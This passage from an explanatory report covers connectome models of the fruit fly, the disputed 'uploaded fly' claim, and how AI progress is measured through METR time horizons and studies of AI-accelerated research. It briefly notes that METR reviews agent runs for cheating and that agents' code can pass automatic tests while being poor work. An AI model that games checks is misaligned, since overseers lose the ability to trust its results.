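The most influential model so far uses the older map. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, after Shiu had developed it as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. It consists of "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, among the simplest that produce spikes. Each neuron has a voltage V that rises or falls with its input and otherwise leaks back toward a resting value:

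τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks, and it is the same for every neuron, as are the resting voltage and the threshold. The effect of a spike in neuron j on neuron i is

w_ij = s_j × n_ij × W

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, taken from the connectome. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, based on software that predicts the neuron's chemical messenger from the microscope images. W is a single number for the whole brain and the only one the team had to fit. They chose it so that strongly activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

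The team then activated other sensory neurons in the model and looked at which cells responded. They concentrated on feeding and on antennal grooming, in which the fly brushes its antennae with its front legs. They checked the model's predictions against calcium imaging and against experiments in which biologists had silenced or activated the same neurons in living flies. The predictions were right in 91% of 164 cases. The model also produced a new prediction, that a little-known group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding.

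The model has only one adjustable number, which is too few to fit 164 results, so most of its success must come from the wiring. But feeding and grooming depend on short pathways that biologists already knew well, which made them easier to get right than behaviours such as courtship or navigation. The model also has large omissions. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. It leaves out gap junctions, learning and the slow effects of chemicals such as dopamine, whose action is modelled as ordinary excitation.

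A second model, of the fly's visual system, combined wiring data with a little training. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of a small region, repeated it across the visual field to make a network of about 45,000 neurons, and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. Although they did not train it on recordings of neurons, the network reproduced known properties of the fly's motion-sensing cells. It did much worse when the team altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses.

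### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean itself and then eats. On 8 March its chief executive called the result "a real uploaded animal" and put its "behavior accuracy" at 91% (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*).

Two days later the company explained the system. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), it joins Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

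1. Something happens to the body, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates the response.
3. The program reads a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into an instruction such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

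The walking controllers, not the brain model, coordinate the legs, and they had already learned to do so by imitating real flies. The team at Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects speed or turning. The simulated vision hardly influences the fly's behaviour, and Eon calls it "decorative".

The 91% figure matches the score of Shiu's model, which had no body, on the 164 comparisons with real flies, so it does not appear to measure the virtual fly's behaviour. Eon reports no accuracy test of the combined system in its technical account.

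Shiu is also one of the five authors of the report that set the requirements for a minimal emulation, and he has disclosed that he owns shares in Eon. The brain model does fairly well against those requirements:

| Requirement | The fly brain model |
|---|---|
| Approximately all neurons | More than 127,400 of 139,255 in the 2024 version, or 91% |
| Accurate connectome | Yes, for the brain |
| Different types of neuron | Only in whether a neuron excites or inhibits |
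| At least point neurons | Yes |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes |

At 91%, the model passes the 90% threshold but not the 95% one. Eon says its own version has about 140,000 neurons, which would pass both. The model is weakest on cell types, because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties, which removes most of the differences between them. It also falls short of Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest level of emulation, because it is silent without stimulation and so neither sleeps nor wakes. As of 2025, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with its normal background activity.

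The virtual fly as a whole is much further from an emulation than its brain model is, because the simulated neurons do not produce most of what a viewer sees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and give much the same video. By the essay's standard, Eon could fairly have announced the first closed loop between a connectome-based brain model and a virtual body. Andregg replied to such criticism that uploading is a matter of degree. The essay answers that this view would make Shiu's model a partial upload even before Eon gave it a body, and that the word "upload" would then lose its meaning.

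Other neuroscientists objected. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying the result was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin or an embodied model". Criticism also came from people who want emulation to succeed. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for the field to agree on definitions and on tests of success.

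In reply, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They randomly wired the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into forces at the fly's leg joints, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though the neuron model came from an animal without legs.

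The sphinx's trained network converted worm activity directly into joint forces, whereas Eon says it sent a few hand-picked signals to controllers that could already walk. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts. In both cases a trained component supplied the leg movements, so realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is right. The journal eLife, which published the work in August, judged the evidence for this basic point solid but asked for more extensive analysis. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that an obvious control for future claims would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the animal behaves differently.

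After the male fly's map was published in September, people connected it to the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber in a second wave of demonstrations. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber player said it was overtrained on one song and did not generalise to others. The new map removes one of Eon's difficulties, because modellers can now include the nerve cord instead of guessing what it does. They still have to find out how the cord's motor neurons move the muscles.

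### Mouse and human tissue

The mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is 420 to 460 times larger. Most of the map is still uncorrected software output. By January 2025, people had corrected about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

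The MICrONS researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse before they cut up the tissue, so their data can show how wiring relates to activity in a mammal. Other groups are working toward samples of 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes.

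In humans, the largest sample mapped in similar detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have nevertheless run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons describes one that used about 14,000 graphics processors and took two minutes to simulate each second of activity. The run was a test of the computers, which spent most of their time passing signals to one another. The model's wiring could not have come from a human connectome, because nobody has one.

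### Inferring activity from wiring

The table shows how much of each nervous system researchers have mapped and how many of its neurons they have recorded at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Share mapped | Share recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | About 1% |
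| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | 1–2% |
| Human | 86 billion | Under a millionth | Close to 0% |

The fly's brain has been fully mapped, but little of its activity has been recorded, partly because the brain is full of air tubes that scatter light. In mice, recordings currently cover more neurons than maps do, but maps will probably overtake them. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 mm of a mouse's brain. Mapping uses dead tissue, which can be sliced thin and imaged for as long as necessary, and the cost per neuron has been falling. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

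Emulating a mouse or a person will therefore require working out what most neurons do from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both wiring and activity, and then applying them to larger brains. For example, if neurons of the same type behave alike, biologists could measure a few of each type and apply the results to the rest.

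Advocates can point to the fly's compass, a physical ring of neurons whose wiring explains how activity moves around it as the fly turns. The feeding, vision and eye-position models also all made correct predictions from wiring and a few added facts. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist and member of the FlyWire Consortium, describes such results as the beginning of an entirely new field.

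A wiring map can also reduce the number of measurements that modellers need. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, too many to test one by one, but only about 0.01% of those pairs, or about 2 million, share a synapse. In 2024 a group proposed measuring the strength of just those connections by stimulating neurons and watching the response. The plan assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. This was not always true in the worm experiments, and nobody has tested it across a whole fly brain.

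Critics doubt that rules learned in flies will carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that wiring determines much of their function, whereas learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. Synapse counts may therefore be a good guide to what a fly's circuits do, while in a mouse the strengths that individual synapses acquire through experience could matter more. Turaga, who co-authored the fly vision model, told The Transmitter that connectome models in general do not capture the electrical properties of individual neurons or the chemicals that change how neurons communicate, and that the models on their own have no body.

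Any such model is also hard to check, because different errors can cancel out. If a modeller makes both the excitatory and the inhibitory synapses too strong, the neurons may still fire at the right rate. A 2020 model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute in Seattle had a similar problem. Its designers adjusted the connections to match the firing they had recorded, and some of its predictions about wiring were later confirmed. But when another group looked at a different signal, the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex, the model was wrong. They improved it by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. Tests in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off are harder to pass by accident, so Shiu's comparisons with silenced and activated neurons are better evidence than a lifelike video.

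### What fixed tissue retains

Every connectome comes from dead, chemically fixed tissue, which shows that fixation can preserve a brain's wiring down to single synapses. Electron microscopes reveal little about the tissue's molecules, such as the receptors that help set a synapse's strength or the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires.

Some of the molecules that electron microscopy misses survive fixation and can be located with expansion microscopy. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which spreads the tissue's parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them, and attach coloured labels to particular proteins. One group has located more than 20 proteins in a single mouse brain sample this way. But that is a small fraction of the proteins at a synapse, and as of October 2025 nobody had produced a connectome with molecular labels.

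It is also unclear whether fixed tissue preserves enough information to recover what a particular animal had learned. None of the models described here was built to reproduce a memory of the individual whose brain was mapped. Shiu's model also could not form new memories, because its synaptic strengths never change.

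## What has been demonstrated in artificial intelligence

Unlike nanofactories and brain emulations, AI systems already do paid work, so the open question is how general their abilities are. They have done software work that would take a person months and have settled famous problems in mathematics. They do much worse on work that cannot be checked automatically.

### Software, mathematics and a simulated robot

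AI companies now sell agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. By early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR and writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that such projects would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected.

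Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) describes two larger trials from the same period. Each project would have taken a person 3 to 30 years. The author judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One of the resulting programs matched or beat an existing commercial-scale product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The author spent an hour or two writing instructions and had to prompt the agents to continue when they stopped too early.

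AI progressed faster in mathematics than some forecasters had expected. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a map built from polynomials can always be undone by another such map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Checking the counterexample requires little more than calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, according to *A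 digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, July 2026).

Both problems were precisely stated, and mathematicians had chosen them long before AI worked on them. The results show that AI can find ideas that generations of experts missed, but they provide less evidence about whether it can decide which questions are worth asking.

Controlling a body is very different from writing code or proofs. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. AGI requires only cognitive work, so these failures aren't direct evidence against it, but a robot that failed about 40% of the time would be of little use in a factory.

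### How a time horizon is measured

A list of achievements doesn't tell a forecaster how fast AI is improving. For that, many people rely on a chart from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. It shows each AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the AI completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

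1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
3. It runs each AI six times on every task, and reviewers look at suspicious runs for cheating.
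4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success and t is the task's length, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects the AI's ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 4 to 1. If β is 0.6 and an AI's 50% horizon is 10 hours, the log-odds must rise by ln 4, or about 1.39, to reach 80%. This requires halving the task's length about 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is about 2 hours.

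A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 10 hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore often produce the same failure.

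METR's human testers started each task without background knowledge, as a new hire or freelancer would. METR thinks their times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because people in their ordinary jobs already know the codebase and the project's history.

### The update of November 2026

AI improved so quickly that METR began to run out of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

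On 20 November METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

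The rate depends on the period and on the tasks. The table converts METR's doubling times into growth per year.

| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
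| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, partly by lowering the estimates for older models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Every row of the table still shows exponential growth, and the more recent rates are all faster than the long-run rate.

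AI models did much worse on METR's open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

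The models are also improving at this work. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". An employer would still want better from someone hired to design tests, and METR's staff had no use for the designs they saw.

### How much the chart depends on its assumptions

A horizon in hours looks like a physical measurement, but it is a statistical estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The two Berkeley statisticians questioned the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In METR's formula the log-odds fall in a straight line as log₂(t) rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve f, the same for every AI, that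 could bend but never fall:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The tasks were divided into five groups, and the results in each group were predicted from the other four. The flexible curve scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy tested, including versions of the Brier score.

The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Improving an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

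Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend. Release dates aren't used to fit the horizons, so the formula can't have created the trend. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in hours are misleading.

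The problem could return with longer tasks. The data they used stopped at about 30 hours, and they saw no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond that. If it flattened again among tasks that take a week or a month, AI would appear to advance faster than it had.

The human times are uncertain as well. METR's professionals typically made about four attempts at each task, and experts supplied the figure for the 29% of tasks where the tests gave no valid time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. If the testers as a group differed in speed from typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.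 METR also leaves out the attempts in which people failed, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

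These checks support the growth rate on METR's tasks better than they support any particular time horizon in hours. None of them shows that the tasks resemble ordinary work. Nguyen and Fithian assumed that they do, but noted that in video understanding METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes a human and whether an AI succeeds at it. They also noted that another group found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in those areas, because an AI may fail a five-minute task and pass a five-hour one.

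### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well their agents do the tasks that employees give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data with horizons estimated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

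These ratios compare the companies' data with Naam's estimates, not METR measurements. Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon. A second comparison used the best model available on 1 September 2026, which has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

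In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI did not say how often the intern succeeds. In November the company published more figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

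A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of less than four hours, while METR estimates about a working week for recent models. If the models are comparable, the gap is at least tenfold at 50% success too, so the choice of the stricter 80% standard does not fully explain Naam's result.

Some of the gap could come from how METR and OpenAI assign lengths to tasks. METR measures how long newcomers take. If OpenAI uses the time its own researchers would need, a task it lists as two hours might take one of METR's testers a day.

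According to Naam, critics object that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible. The choice of index can explain only part of the difference. If the benchmark-based horizons were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33 to 14. Nobody outside Anthropic can properly test whether the company is far ahead, because it has not released comparable data.

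Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for Naam's argument than they may appear. The AI in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Some tasks cannot be done by anyone, perhaps because the request is confused or a file is missing. If 15% of the AI's tasks at every length are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to 24 minutes. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to about 4 minutes, a thirtyfold drop from the original 2 hours, even though the AI's ability has not changed. At 20%, there is no 80% horizon at all, because the AI would have to succeed at every possible task.

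METR removes confusing and broken tasks from its set, so they do not lower its horizons. A fair comparison would require data on how often OpenAI's and Google's employees complete the same tasks themselves. The ratios of 33 and 41 are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents reliably do in a real workplace, but until the companies publish that data, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the agents' lack of skill.

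### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

The argument about horizons stems from a dispute about generality. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, but much skilled work can't be checked that way. A manager who chooses a research direction, for example, may not learn for years whether it was a good one.

Redwood Research's essay gives two reasons why easy checking helps AI so much. The first is that developers train AI with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and an automatic check can provide rewards millions of times. The second is that an AI can check its own work as it goes. An agent writing a compiler, for example, can build a set of test programs, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. Poor decisions then do little lasting damage because the tests expose them.

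The essay argues that the help during work matters more. It expects AI to do much better on tasks that an agent can easily check for itself than on tasks that only the developers can check, with a smaller gap between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. In March 2026 its author estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software work that needed few new ideas as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies as on METR's. If the horizon on METR's tasks was 12 hours, the figure for Opus 4.6, the same AI would have had a horizon of about six working weeks on the easily checked work and four to six hours on the internal tasks. OpenAI's November data suggest that the difference between METR's tasks and internal ones is larger than Redwood estimated, or has grown since.

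METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, which gives some support to the view that the skills will carry over, though the horizons there start from very different lengths. The grades for evaluation design also rose within a year. The mathematics results weaken one of Redwood's reservations from March, that AI was poor at work that depends on new ideas, because someone has to think of a disproof even if it may be easy to check.

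They can also argue that AI doesn't need good judgement to change how research is done. Much progress in AI comes from fairly routine experiments, so fast agents with mediocre judgement could still accelerate it if people supplied the ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic, which found that AI capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is evidence that AI is useful to researchers, but it would be weaker evidence of AGI, because an AGI would have to supply the judgement as well.

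Sceptics reply that the available tests favour AI. Naam observes that benchmark designers need tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out the messier parts of a job. METR's own work supports this. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. A program can pass every automatic test and still be hard to maintain because it is badly organised.

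The slow improvement of judgement also has a plausible cause. Redwood's author thinks that good judgement in one field does not transfer well to others, and that outside heavily trained fields it comes mostly from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The author estimates that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. When the author tried to automate safety research, bad judgement was the biggest obstacle. Agents could do a day to a few weeks' worth of simple projects, often by making up for poor choices with a lot of extra work.

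METR (2026) found the same unevenness when it examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model substantially better than its predecessor on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the model's results in a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

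Sceptics are right that AGI does not yet exist, if it is defined as matching skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A system that designs no useful evaluations and completes fewer than half of its developers' half-day research tasks does not meet that definition. The disagreement about the future is harder to resolve because open-ended work has no measure equivalent to the time horizon. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" shows improvement, but two grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

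## Getting from a trend to a date

An extrapolation turns past measurements into a date by extending their trend until it reaches a target. This assumes that the measure tracks progress toward the goal, that the trend will continue, and that we know what level of the measure is enough to reach the goal. A forecaster who is wrong about only one of these premises can still be decades out. For AGI there are plenty of data, but people dispute all three premises. Brain emulation has a forty-year record of falling costs, but only for mapping the brain's wiring. Nobody has kept a comparable record for molecular nanotechnology.

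### The doubling calculation

AI forecasters often start from METR's time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially. If a horizon of H₀ doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and reaching a target horizon H takes

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

Suppose the starting point is 12 hours, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The target is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. That would take 27 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, and 52 months at the seven months per doubling that METR first reported.

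The starting point may be too high. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI applies here, the starting point falls to 22 minutes, which adds five doublings.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |
| 22 minutes | 45 months (November 2029) | 87 months (May 2033) |

So a 33-fold disagreement about the time horizon of today's AI moves the date by only one and a half to three years. This is why the essay *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its current level. But the two horizons may be growing at different rates, since OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend. If the 22-minute horizon doubled once a year, it would take more than twelve years to reach 2,000 hours.

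The choice of 2,000 hours is arbitrary, but tripling it would add only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace. It would matter far more if completing tasks of any length were not enough for AGI. An AI might finish year-long projects that a program can score but still choose research directions badly. The calculation would then give a date for something other than AGI.

### Reasons for the pace to change

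Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace that year or the next, because AI developers could not keep rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they spent on reinforcement learning. A share that starts at 1% can double only six or seven times before it takes up the whole budget. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget. The argument is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November, when Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement.

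Progress could also speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested each curve's predictions on data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

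A new training method of this kind can make the line steeper once. If AI is speeding up AI research, the line could keep getting steeper, because each better model would help build the next one sooner. Both explanations fit much of the same data but imply very different dates.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up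 the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3.

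METR then guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

The 1.9-fold estimate has a published basis, but readers cannot check the 80% figure, which is the opinion of a well-informed group. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The missing material includes measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, says the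 reasons for crediting AI are also redacted. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra did a rough consistency check. An AI's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress in turn requires researchers and computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

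software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times to allow for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the comparison works only if experiment compute did not grow faster than before.

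### Other explanations for the speed-up

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiment compute. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. METR had ruled out the compute used for training finished models, which is a separate budget. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

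The exponents show roughly why. If labour and experiment compute grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the combined growth rate, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The split between labour and compute matters for a forecast, even though one could credit AI with both, since the company bought the extra compute because of AI. Copies of a good AI researcher are cheap to make, but data centres take time and money to build, so progress that needs both is less likely to keep accelerating.

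The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the change. After METR's study, nostalgebraist separated the public capability scores by company in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024. Each company's rate of progress has roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

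Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a related view, that Anthropic's model Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace never changed. He grants that the public models alone could support this view, but says the unreleased models METR included rule it out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a good answer to the single-jump view, but not to nostalgebraist, who accepts that Anthropic's line became steeper and stayed that way. Only a further rise in the rate would distinguish that explanation from METR's, and one year of scores is too little to show such a rise clearly.

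### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

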